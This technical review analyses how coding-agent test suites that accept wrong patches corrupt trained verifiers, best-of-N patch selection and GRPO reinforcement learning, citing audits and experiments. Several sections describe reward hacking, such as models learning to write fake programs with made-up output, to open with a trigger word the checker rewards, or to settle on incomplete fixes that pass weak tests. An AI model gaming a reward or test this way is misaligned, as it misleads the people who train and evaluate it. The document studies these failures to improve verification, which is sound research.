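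Even the honest parts of a trajectory, though, are unreliable evidence for detecting false passes. An agent that overlooked `into` will probably report success as confidently as one that handled it, and any checks it ran are likely to omit `into` too. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) withheld the trajectory from every grader it compared, so that an agent's reasoning could not affect the score. The ablation in R2E-Gym suggests that withholding the trajectory can make a verifier less accurate.

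How well a verifier chooses can also depend on which model wrote the attempts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a small verifier on 4,238 trajectories from SWE-Gym. They had it choose among four attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task where some attempts had passed and others had failed. Its choices passed 3.9 percentage points more often than random choices when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the attempts, but 8.8 points less often when Claude Opus 4.5 did.

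Wang and colleagues also report the verifier's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. The verifier reached 0.59 on SWE-bench, where guessing gives 0.5, even though it chose among attempts worse than chance. Both results are possible because AUC also compares attempts at different tasks. A verifier can therefore score above 0.5 by recognising easy tasks, which doesn't help it choose among several attempts at one task. *SWE-RM* (2025), which presents another trained verifier, argues conversely that good choices alone don't show that a verifier's scores are reliable enough for reinforcement learning.

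The AUC fell to 0.45 on work that agents had done for real users, where success meant that the agent's code survived in the version the project finally merged. False passes may have contributed, but the experiment cannot separate them from other causes. The verifier was small, the users' requests were unlike SWE-Gym's issues, and developers remove working code for many reasons.

### Why high accuracy can hide inherited errors

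Hu and Chong tested SWE-Critix on 43,445 attempts at issues it had not seen in training. The tests accepted 28,741 of them, so a model that always answered YES would have been right 66% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Passing attempts accepted | Failing attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always YES | 66% | 100% | 0% |
| Base model, before training | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After learning from explanations | 66% | 67% | 62% |
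| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

The rise from 57% to 78% overstates the effect of the training. Always answering YES would have scored 66%. The base model answered NO only 68 times, and it scored below 66% mainly because many of its answers were unreadable. The final verifier scored 12 points higher than always answering YES. On the R2E-Gym part of the test set, it was right 62% of the time, while always answering YES would have scored 68%. It did much better on SWE-smith, at 82%.

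The final verifier accepted 5,278 (36%) of the 14,704 attempts that failed the hidden tests. Wrong patches that pass the tests are probably harder for it to reject, because similar patches were labeled as successes in its training data. The test set cannot measure how much harder, because its labels come from the same kind of hidden tests as the training labels.

A verifier that reproduced every test result would have an accuracy of 100% despite accepting every false pass, and it would lose accuracy if it correctly rejected one. Nobody has audited the passes in this test set, but the earlier audits suggest how large the effect could be. If 26% of the passes were false, as in the SWE-Gym audit, almost 7,500 labels would be wrong, and a perfect judge of correctness would score 83%. Rajan used a narrower definition of a wrong patch and found a share of about 6% in training data from SWE-smith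 and R2E-Gym. At that rate, a perfect judge would score 96%. SWE-Critix rejected 4,242 passing attempts, and all of those rejections count as mistakes, though some may have been right.

A verifier can still score higher on new issues by accepting wrong patches. Hu and Chong chose their test issues at random, so many probably come from projects that also appear in the training data. If one project's tests consistently fail to check types, patches with type errors can be labeled correct in both the training and test data, and a verifier that has learned to accept them looks more accurate.

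The same limitation applies to models that judge patches without special training. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged 200 patches with 93% accuracy when given the gold patch and the hidden fail-to-pass tests. The test results again served as the correct answers, so this figure measures how well the model can predict test outcomes by reading the tests. If a wrong patch passed and the model predicted that it would, the prediction counted as correct.

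It may be better to examine the patches on which a grader and the tests disagree. Raghavendra and colleagues did this with a grader that had not learned from test labels. An agent explores the repository and writes a checklist of what a good patch should do, and a second model marks each patch against it. From a sample of 100 tasks, they took patches that had passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist, and had GPT-5 review the checklist items those patches had failed. GPT-5 judged 54% of these items useful, most often because they identified a missed root cause or an unhandled edge case. The other 46% included items that required one particular fix or repeated another item.

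*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that its judge, also a language model that marks patches against a list of criteria, declared 219 of 504 passing patches invalid. For five patches it cited compilation errors, although all five had run and passed the tests. When the judge and the tests disagree, either can therefore be wrong, and finding out which requires evidence independent of both.

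### Testing a verifier on confirmed false passes

The SWE-Gym audit provides evidence of this kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest using their 484 false passes, each with an executed counterexample, as a benchmark for verifiers. A team could test a verifier on them as follows:

1. Keep the audited tasks out of the verifier's training data.
2. Collect three groups of patches for these tasks: the 484 false passes, the roughly 680 passing patches that both of the audit's models labelled correct, and some patches that failed the tests.
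3. Score every patch and compare how often the verifier accepts each group.

The evaluation needs correct patches because a verifier that rejected everything would catch all 484 false passes. It needs failing patches to show whether the verifier has learned anything beyond the test results. For example, a verifier might accept 85% of the correct patches and 35% of the failing ones. If it also accepted 80% of the false passes, it would mostly be reproducing the test results. An acceptance rate of only 45% would mean that something had offset the errors in the labels, perhaps the pooling of tasks described above.

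Comparing patches within a task is even more informative. The pandas task has six passing patches, five of them wrong. A verifier that has only learned which tasks are easy would give all six about the same score, whereas one that has learned to judge the code should rank the correct patch first.

The 484 patches come from only 224 tasks, and patches for the same task often share a mistake, so they are not independent. For a measured acceptance rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points if they were independent, and 6.5 points in the worst case, where each task counts as a single observation. Small differences between two verifiers could therefore be due to chance.

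The collection contains only regressions, so the incomplete fix in the worked example could not appear in it unless it also broke something. To cover incomplete fixes, a team would need to add patches that fail a check of a requirement stated in the issue, such as those that Yao and colleagues showed to be wrong with tests written for each patch.

The audit counted a patch only if both of its models labeled it incorrect, so these 484 patches leave out mistakes that language models tend to overlook. Some of the missing patches would probably be harder to catch, so a verifier built on a language model may look better on the 484 than it would on all false passes. The audit's human check also suggests that some of the 484 are correct, so even an excellent verifier might accept some.

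The verifiers from SWE-Gym and from Wang and colleagues were trained on SWE-Gym tasks, so a fair test would require retraining them without the audited tasks. SWE-Critix was trained on other collections, so its developers would only have to check for overlap with the audited tasks. But it takes whole trajectories as input, so testing it would require the record of each attempt as well as the patch.

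Few direct measurements of this kind exist. Zhang and colleagues published their audit in late November 2026, and no trained verifier appears to have a published score on the 484 patches.

### Evidence from older patch classifiers

The closest measurements come from automated program repair, which was generating patches and checking them with tests long before coding agents existed. Researchers in that field call a patch plausible if it passes the tests, and overfitting if it passes but is wrong. According to *ComPass* (2026), a 2015 study found that most plausible patches were overfitting. Researchers have since trained classifiers to separate correct patches from overfitting ones.

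These classifiers have an advantage over a verifier that learns from test results because their training data include passing patches labeled "overfitting". Those labels are at least meant to separate wrong patches that pass the tests from correct ones.

*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that detect wrong patches, using only patches that had passed the tests. The patches were for bugs in Java projects and came in two sets. One had 819 patches from ten older repair tools, of which 129 were correct, and the other had 170 patches from RepairLLaMA, a fine-tuned language model, of which 63 were correct. The labels came from comparison with the developers' fixes and from human review, with extra tests for the older tools' patches. LLM4PatchCorrect, a classifier based on a language model, had the highest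 accuracy on both sets.

| Tool | Source of the patches | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Ten older tools | 87% | 45% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | RepairLLaMA | 77% | 37% |
| Invalidator | Ten older tools | 35% | 92% |
| Invalidator | RepairLLaMA | 12% | 89% |

LLM4PatchCorrect caught most of the wrong patches that passed the tests, but also rejected more than half of the correct ones. Another trained classifier in the study rejected 71% of the wrong patches from the older tools and kept only 27% of the correct ones. Invalidator kept more of the correct patches but also accepted more of the wrong ones. On RepairLLaMA's patches, none of the five tools that Williams and colleagues compared was clearly better than chance on a measure that combines both kinds of error.

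They also counted how many patches a developer would have to read before finding a correct one. Random picking beat the tools in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the tool. One reason may be that many bugs had only a few passing patches, so random picking found a correct one quickly, while a classifier could discard the only correct patch.

The classifiers seem to have particular trouble with small changes. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Attributed Patch Semantic Graph for Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (2025) describes a wrong patch for a bug in a Java mathematics library that both LLM4PatchCorrect and the paper's own classifier accepted. The patch barely changed what the code did, so the classifiers had little information to classify it with. A patch that omits one argument or one branch may be hard to classify for the same reason.

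These results don't show how well a current verifier would do, because the classifiers are older, the bugs are all in Java, and between 63% and 84% of the passing patches were wrong, far more than the audits found for coding agents. When fewer passing patches are wrong, a filter with the same error rates discards more correct patches for each wrong one it removes. If 26 of 100 passing patches were wrong, as in the SWE-Gym audit, and LLM4PatchCorrect filtered them with the error rates it had on RepairLLaMA's patches, about 6 wrong patches and 27 correct ones would remain. The share of wrong patches would fall from 26% to 18%, but the filter would discard 47 of the 74 correct patches.

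## How reinforcement learning rewards a wrong patch that passes

*The Verification Horizon* points out that when hidden tests reward the policy directly, a false pass reinforces the wrong patch. How strongly depends on the other attempts at the same task. Over a whole run, the effect also depends on whether the tests accept a given mistake every time or only by chance.

### From test results to advantages

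Zhang and colleagues trained their SWE-Gym agents with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method. The policy attempts each task several times, eight in their case, and these attempts form a group. GRPO compares each attempt's reward r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, with the rest of the group to get the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

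The next training step raises the probability of everything the policy wrote in that attempt, including its commands and edits, if the advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change, although most versions of GRPO limit how much a single step can change the probability.

Suppose that two of eight attempts at the pandas task are correct, two ignore the `into` argument but pass, and four fail. Half of the attempts pass, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each pass gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1.00, and each failure gets −1.00. If the tests had caught the two wrong patches, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433:

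| Attempt | Advantage if the tests accept the wrong patches | Advantage if the tests reject them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Patch that ignores `into` | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Failed attempt | −1.00 | −0.58 |

With the weak tests, training reinforces the wrong patch instead of discouraging it. It also reinforces the correct patch about 40% less, because a pass is less unusual when four attempts pass than when two do.

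A false pass gets its largest advantage when it is the only pass in a group of eight attempts. The mean reward is then 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the false pass gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. If the tests had caught the wrong patch, all eight attempts would have failed, and the policy would have learned nothing from the task. The SWE-Gym audit found that false passes were common even on tasks where only one attempt in eight passed, so this case is not rare.

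If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The group then has no effect on the policy, even if seven of the eight patches are wrong. If the tests had caught those seven, the one correct patch would have had an advantage of +2.65.

The exact numbers depend on the version of GRPO. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and would reduce +2.65 to +2.47. *Checking the Checkers* describes variants including Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which discards groups in which all rewards are equal. Under Dr. GRPO, a lone false pass would get +0.875 and each of four passes would get +0.5. Both variants treat a false pass the same as a correct one. When a trained verifier supplies the reward, the same formula applies to its scores.

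### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Random errors occur independently on each attempt, while persistent errors recur with the same kind of patch. Even when the two are equally common, they can push the policy in opposite directions.

Suppose that out of every eight attempts, the policy writes on average two complete fixes, two incomplete fixes and four failed attempts. The tests accept every complete fix and a third of the wrong patches. If their errors are random, each wrong patch of either kind has a one-in-three chance of passing. If they are persistent, every incomplete fix passes and every failed attempt is rejected. Half of all attempts pass in both cases, so in large groups a pass is worth about +1 and a failure about −1. The average advantages are then:

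| Kind of patch | Random errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Complete fix | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Incomplete fix | −0.33 | +1.00 |
| Failed attempt | −0.33 | −1.00 |

When test errors are random, an incomplete fix may pass by chance, but over many attempts the failures outweigh the passes and training makes such fixes rarer. Persistent errors cause training to reinforce every incomplete fix as strongly as a complete one, however many attempts are made. Training still removes the attempts that fail, but once every attempt passes, there is no signal left to remove the remaining incomplete fixes.

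Errors are also less likely to average out when they cluster in the same groups. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers that a small model gave to mathematics problems. Simple rule-based programs checked the answers, and the programs' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a group. Eight answers therefore carry about as much information about the errors as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones would. One likely reason for the correlation is that answers to the same problem tend to have the same form, such as a fraction, which a checker may misread every time. Xin cautions that differences in difficulty between problems could also produce some of the correlation.

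Nobody appears to have made the same measurement for patches. But five of the six passing patches for the pandas task were wrong, so false passes can cluster in one task.

### When a policy can learn despite random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much random error GRPO can withstand. The answer depends on the difference between two rates:

J = true-pass rate − false-pass rate.

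The true-pass rate is the share of correct patches that the tests accept, so J equals the factor 1 − f − b from the formula for a verifier's scores. J is 1 for perfect tests and 0 for tests that accept wrong patches as often as correct ones.

Let p be the share of attempts at a task that are wrong. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, Rad and colleagues find that p changes at the rate

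dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy gives both correct and wrong answers. If J is above zero, wrong answers therefore become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Within the first case, more errors mean slower learning but the same destination, which is what the paper's title refers to. At J = 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps as with perfect tests.

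The derivation makes several assumptions:

- The chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, so all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.
- Training takes small steps and uses fresh attempts from the current policy each time.
- The policy already solves the task occasionally. If it never does, there is no correct answer to reinforce.
- Training has no KL penalty, a common extra term that discourages the policy from moving far from the original model. With one, the share of wrong answers settles above zero.

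By this measure, the tests in the earlier audits are well inside the safe range. SWE-Gym's false-pass rate was roughly 21% by the earlier estimate, which gives J = 0.79 if the tests accept every correct patch. Even tests that accepted half of the wrong patches and rejected a third of the correct ones would have a J of about 0.17.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on short Python problems. They trained the model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems in groups of eight attempts, after randomly flipping some of the test results. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The model solved 12.8% of 594 separate problems before training, and afterwards it solved:

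| J | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The experiment clearly shows the change of direction at J = 0, but it gives less support to the claim that errors only slow learning down, because none of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one. At J = 0.7 the model gained 5.8 points, compared with 8 points with correct rewards. It might have gained the rest with more training, but a team with a fixed budget would end up with a worse model.

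The two runs at J = 0.3 also differ, with false passes doing more damage than false fails. Rad and colleagues relate this to how fast wrong answers disappear late in training, but by their own formulas, wrong answers should disappear faster in the run with only false passes, which did worse. The factor J / σ explains the difference better. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, it is about 1.6 when all the errors are false fails and 0.7 when they are all false passes. With only false passes, about three quarters of attempts pass, most of them wrong, so a correct pass stands out less. Groups of only eight attempts would narrow the gap, because with only false fails, many groups contain no pass.

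The theory also predicts that when a task has several kinds of correct answer, the one most common at the start eventually replaces the others, because its attempts reinforce one another more often. GRPO responds to rewards, so the same should hold for an incomplete fix that always passes the tests. If the policy starts with 30% incomplete fixes, 20% complete fixes of a single kind and 50% failures, the equations predict that it will end up writing only the incomplete fix. This prediction assumes unlimited training on one task. Zhang and colleagues' agents saw each task only two or three times, so what they learned from other tasks probably mattered more.

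### Flipping test results on short programs

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied how different patterns of random error affect training. They used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each, and trained mainly the model Qwen3 8B, with 16 attempts per problem. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty for answers that contained no code block. They corrupted the test results in four ways:

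- flipping each result separately, so that one attempt's pass on one test might become a failure
- flipping all of one attempt's results
- flipping one test's results for every attempt in the group
- flipping every result in the group.

Most of the experiments used the last kind. The table gives the average reward on 90 validation problems near the end of training, scored with the uncorrupted tests:

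| Chance of flipping the whole group | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

The loss was under one percentage point up to 20%. But with only three to six runs per setting, the true loss at 20% could plausibly be as large as 2.9 points.

Flipping a whole group does unusually little harm. It turns every advantage into its opposite, for example from +1.00 to −1.00. If this happens with probability 0.2, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its normal size and keeps the correct sign. The rankings within a group are either entirely right or entirely reversed. Errors in individual attempts mix up the rankings, and they did more harm. At a flip rate of 10%, the final reward was 0.883 when whole groups flipped, 0.863 when single attempts did and 0.852 when single test results did, compared with 0.884 without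 errors. The last two figures come from two runs each.

None of the four patterns matches a test that always misses the same mistake. Flipping one test's results for a whole group comes closest, since every attempt meets the same faulty test. But such a flip also makes correct programs fail, and Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up. Each problem came up about 33 times in 260 steps, so the errors had many chances to cancel out. Plesner and colleagues state that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots, so the 20% error tolerance they found can't be applied to a test suite that accepts 20% of wrong patches.

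### Planting persistent errors in arithmetic tasks

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied persistent errors under controlled conditions, using a task where they could always tell whether an answer was right. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards groups with equal rewards, and added one faulty rule to the checker at a time. For example, one rule accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", even if the arithmetic was wrong.

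After 500 steps, they scored the models on 500 new problems with the correct checker. The figures are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right:

| Error in the training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
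| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo remained well behind after losing half of its correct rewards. Persistent false fails also delayed learning, but both models stopped using the formula marker that the checker rejected and then learned almost as well as before. When a more extreme rule rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

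A coding agent may not be able to work around false fails in this way. In the SWE-Gym task pandas-dev/pandas-53409, the issue calls for a warning but does not give its text, and the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group from Zhang and colleagues' training runs, all eight attempts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only this test. The policy can't discover a general rule for guessing such sentences, so it has less to learn from these tasks.

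Persistent false passes did much more damage. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, almost every attempt earned a reward by about step 50. Rewards then differed little within each group, and progress stalled, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. The Qwen model still finished far above its original 20.6% (measured at the sampling temperature used in training), but well below the score it reached with correct rewards.

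"Certainly" also led to a plateau. The models opened with the word and then usually worked through the sum correctly. With "python", which led to a collapse, they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. These answers always earned the reward, whereas ordinary step-by-step arithmetic earned it only when the result was right, which at the start was about one time in five. Training therefore favoured the fake program over the working method, and the model lost the ability to do the sums.

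The theory for random errors could not have predicted this, because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, and here the policy could choose a kind that always passed. The checker accepted every correct answer, so its true-pass rate was always 1 and J could never fall below zero. Under the theory, the policy should therefore have improved or, at worst, stayed the same.

### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

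Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with what they call conditional advantage. It measures whether answers containing a trigger t are better or worse than other answers to the same problem:

C(t) = average of A* over all answers that contain t,

where A* is the GRPO advantage calculated from true correctness instead of the faulty reward. Suppose that two of four answers are correct, so correct answers have A* = +1 and wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both correct answers and one wrong answer, C is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = +0.33. If it appears only in one wrong answer, C is −1.

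They tested the idea on about 60 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in between 5% and 15% of the original model's answers. For each phrase, they trained a new model with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the results with OLMo show the pattern:

| Phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
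| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct arithmetic and led to a plateau. For instance, "to the result" comes naturally when adding the next number. What happened to phrases with a negative conditional advantage depended on how common they were. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and disappeared as the model learned to solve problems without it.

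The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" gave the checker similar opportunities for error at the start, but led to 68% and 2% correct answers, respectively. Another experiment halved the range of the checker that accepted answers close to the right one, so that it accepted errors in only one direction. This lowered the initial false-pass rate but made the final result worse, probably because the model learned to err consistently in that direction. In both cases, the initial false-pass rate measured how often the model already made a rewarded mistake, and was a poor guide to what it would learn from the reward.

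Conditional advantage is also hard to use as a forecast because it requires a known trigger and a reliable way to tell which answers are correct. A team that could reliably identify correct answers would not need the faulty checker. The phrases also came from a narrow range of frequencies, so the experiment does not establish a general boundary between rare and common phrases.

### How far an incomplete patch resembles a planted trigger

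A word like "python" works on every problem and takes almost no effort to write. The patch that ignores `into` passes the tests for one pandas task, but it contains no similar text that an agent could learn to reuse for reward on other tasks.

An agent could, however, learn a habit, such as stopping as soon as the case reported in the issue works, without checking related branches or optional arguments. This habit could earn rewards on many tasks with weak tests. Every incomplete fix is wrong, so the conditional advantage of these patches is always zero or negative. It is more useful to ask whether the habit produces more correct patches than the alternatives, and the answer depends on what the alternatives are.

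In the group at the start of this section, the four passes might all come from attempts that made a minimal change, and the four failures from attempts that never found the bug. If attempts were rewarded for true correctness, two of the minimal changes would have an advantage of +1.73 and the other two −0.58, so the habit's conditional advantage would be +0.58. If Egashira and colleagues are right, rewarding the habit should lead to a plateau, where the model fixes more bugs than before but many of its fixes are incomplete.

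Suppose instead that the alternative is more careful work, which produces a complete fix half of the time and otherwise breaks something and fails the tests. Minimal changes pass the weak tests 80% of the time but are complete only 20% of the time. Weak tests would reward minimal changes more often (80% against 50%), while accurate tests would reward careful work more often (50% against 20%). The habit of making minimal changes then has a negative conditional advantage, and rewarding it could make the agent worse. Both examples are hypothetical, and no published study appears to have measured the conditional advantage of such a habit in coding agents.

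Among the checker errors that Egashira and colleagues planted, accepting nearly correct answers most resembles accepting an incomplete patch. There is no trigger word, the accepted mistakes differ from problem to problem, and the model must solve most of the problem to get a reward. In the main experiments, accuracy plateaued. But when they started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, accuracy fell during training unless the checker accepted only errors below 0.01%. They suggest that this model could already get nearly correct answers, so the reward gave it little incentive to improve. An agent that already writes incomplete fixes would similarly have little incentive to complete them if the tests accept them.

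The arithmetic checker accepted near misses on every problem, but only some repository tasks have tests this weak, about 30% of those examined for *Arctic-SWE*, so a bad habit may earn less reward there. When Egashira and colleagues applied the "python" rule only 80% of the time, the model no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% it ignored the word and learned almost normally. The near-miss rule also did less harm when it applied less often. However, they chose at random when each rule applied, whereas weak tests accept the same mistake in the same task every time. An agent might learn which projects have weak tests, just as a verifier might.

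A planted trigger also tends to spread during training, because the policy learns that it brings reward. False passes have not yet been shown to spread this way in training on code. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which trained small models on short programs, false passes were as common in the first steps as later on, and the models had already made the same mistakes before training. On the repository tasks for which Zhang and colleagues wrote stronger tests, those tests rejected about 19% of the passing patches throughout a run that used only the original tests. These false passes look more like mistakes that the policy already made and that training did not discourage than like a trick it learned. But the repository runs lasted only 80 steps, so they could have missed a habit that spreads slowly.

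## Using a trained verifier to choose patches or reward the policy

A trained verifier can choose among an agent's patches or supply the reward in reinforcement learning. If it has learned from false passes to overrate some wrong patches, it will favour them in both cases. In reinforcement learning, the policy can also learn to write more of the kinds of wrong patches that the verifier overrates.

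### Choosing the best of N patches

In best-of-N selection, an agent attempts a task N times, a verifier scores each attempt, and the agent submits the patch with the highest score. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. When the agent made eight attempts, at least one passed the tests on 76.2% of tasks. Using a model that simulates test feedback to choose among the eight raised the solve rate to 70.8%, almost two thirds of the possible gain.

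More attempts raise the chance that one of them is correct, but also the chance that one is wrong and has a very high score. Suppose that 40% of an agent's patches are correct. The verifier ranks most wrong patches below the correct ones, but 3% of the agent's patches are wrong ones that it scores above every correct patch. It then chooses correctly only if the N attempts include a correct patch and no overrated one:

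P(correct choice) = 0.97ᴺ − 0.57ᴺ.

Here 0.97ᴺ is the chance that no attempt is overrated, and 0.57ᴺ is the chance that every attempt is a wrong patch with an ordinary score.

| Attempts | At least one is correct | At least one is overrated | The choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3% | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 11% | 78% |
| 8 | 98% | 22% | 77% |
| 16 | over 99% | 39% | 61% |
| 32 | over 99% | 62% | 38% |

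Choosing a patch with the verifier works best here with five or six attempts. After 32 attempts, the agent has almost certainly written a correct patch, but the verifier usually picks a wrong one.

For *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues trained verifiers on between 500 and 100,000 trajectories and had them choose among up to 32 attempts. As the number of attempts grew, verifiers trained on more than 20,000 trajectories generally chose better, while some trained on fewer than 5,000 chose worse. The researchers' explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain an attempt unlike anything in the training data, and one mistakenly high score is enough to make the verifier choose a wrong patch.

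*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three verifiers on the same agent's attempts. With eight attempts, the paper's own verifier raised the share of tasks solved from 55.0% to 68.2%. The R2E-Gym verifier reached only 59.4% and gained little after about five attempts. The comparison was uneven because the SWE-World verifier is given the gold patch and the text of the hidden tests, which nobody has for a new bug.

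These curves show only errors that the benchmark's tests catch. In an earlier example, the tests accepted every incomplete fix and rejected a tenth of the complete ones, so the best verifier trained on them gave incomplete fixes a score of 1 and complete fixes 0.9. If a fifth of an agent's patches are incomplete, eight attempts will include at least one incomplete fix 83% of the time, and this verifier will always score it above a complete fix. If the benchmark's tests also accept incomplete fixes, the benchmark will count each of those choices as a success.

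### A ceiling that more attempts cannot lift

If the tests accept every complete fix as well, both kinds of fix score 1 and the verifier has to pick between them at random. More attempts then stop helping once the agent has written at least one patch that scores 1. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, analysed the equivalent case for tests, where a model keeps writing programs until one passes. However long it continues, the program it ends up with is correct with probability

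P(correct | pass) = 1 − false share of passes.

If 40% of the patches for a task are complete fixes and 20% are incomplete but pass the tests, choosing a patch because it passes gives a complete fix at most 40 / 60, or 67%, of the time. Extra attempts make it more likely that at least one patch passes, but they don't change the probability that a passing patch is complete.

A weak model may therefore never match a strong one, however many times it resamples. In the earlier example of three policies, the weak policy wrote 10 correct patches and 18 false passes per 100 attempts. If every task had those proportions, resampling until a patch passed the tests would produce a correct patch 36% of the time, less than the middling policy's 40% on a single attempt.

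Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. They used the original tests to accept programs and much larger test suites to judge whether those programs were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests, and several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

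They also found that the share of passes that are false rises with the number of attempts allowed, even though each attempt is independent of the others. This happens because easy problems produce a pass early, so the later passes come mostly from hard problems, where a pass is more likely to be false.

Stroebl and colleagues studied when to stop making further attempts by giving a correct program a value of 1, no answer a value of 0 and a wrong program a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested. Results varied at lower penalties, and the best limit was much higher for the Code Llama models, whose false share rose slowly. With no penalty for wrong programs, there was no reason to limit attempts.

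A verifier has one advantage over tests here, because its score allows a stricter threshold. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) relates the quality of the final choice to the generator's coverage and the checker's ROC curve, which gives the shares of correct and wrong answers accepted at each threshold. Suppose that 40% of patches are correct, and that a threshold of 0.5 accepts 90% of the correct patches and 30% of the wrong ones. The ceiling, which is the share of accepted patches that are correct, is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18) = 67%. If a threshold of 0.9 accepts 45% of the correct patches and 5% of the wrong ones, the ceiling rises to 86%, but more attempts are needed. A stricter threshold can't remove inherited errors if the wrong patches score as high as the correct ones.

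*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) observes that taking more samples keeps raising the share of problems with at least one correct answer, but a vote among the attempts is right only if the most common answer is correct. On the pandas task, where five of the six passing patches were wrong, a vote could easily pick a wrong one.

A verifier that accepts or rejects patches adds its own errors to those it inherits from weak tests. In the test of SWE-Critix by Hu and Chong, 82% of the attempts the verifier accepted had passed the hidden tests. If 26% of those passes were false, as in the SWE-Gym audit, only about 61% of the accepted attempts would be correct. This estimate assumes that the verifier accepts false passes as often as other passes, and ignores correct patches that the tests reject.

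### When the policy learns from the scores

Using the verifier to choose among patches doesn't change the policy, so a kind of patch that makes up 3% of attempts stays at 3%. Reinforcement learning with the verifier's scores makes high-scoring kinds of patch more common, so a wrong kind that the verifier scores highly can eventually make up most attempts, even if it was at first too rare to affect a best-of-eight choice.

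Small differences in score can also have large effects. Suppose all eight attempts at a task pass the tests, six with complete fixes that score 0.90 and two with incomplete fixes that score 0.94. With the tests as the reward, all eight advantages are zero. With the verifier's scores, GRPO gives the incomplete fixes +1.73 and the complete ones −0.58, because it divides by the group's very small standard deviation. If the verifier had scored the complete fixes slightly higher, the same calculation would have helped the policy.

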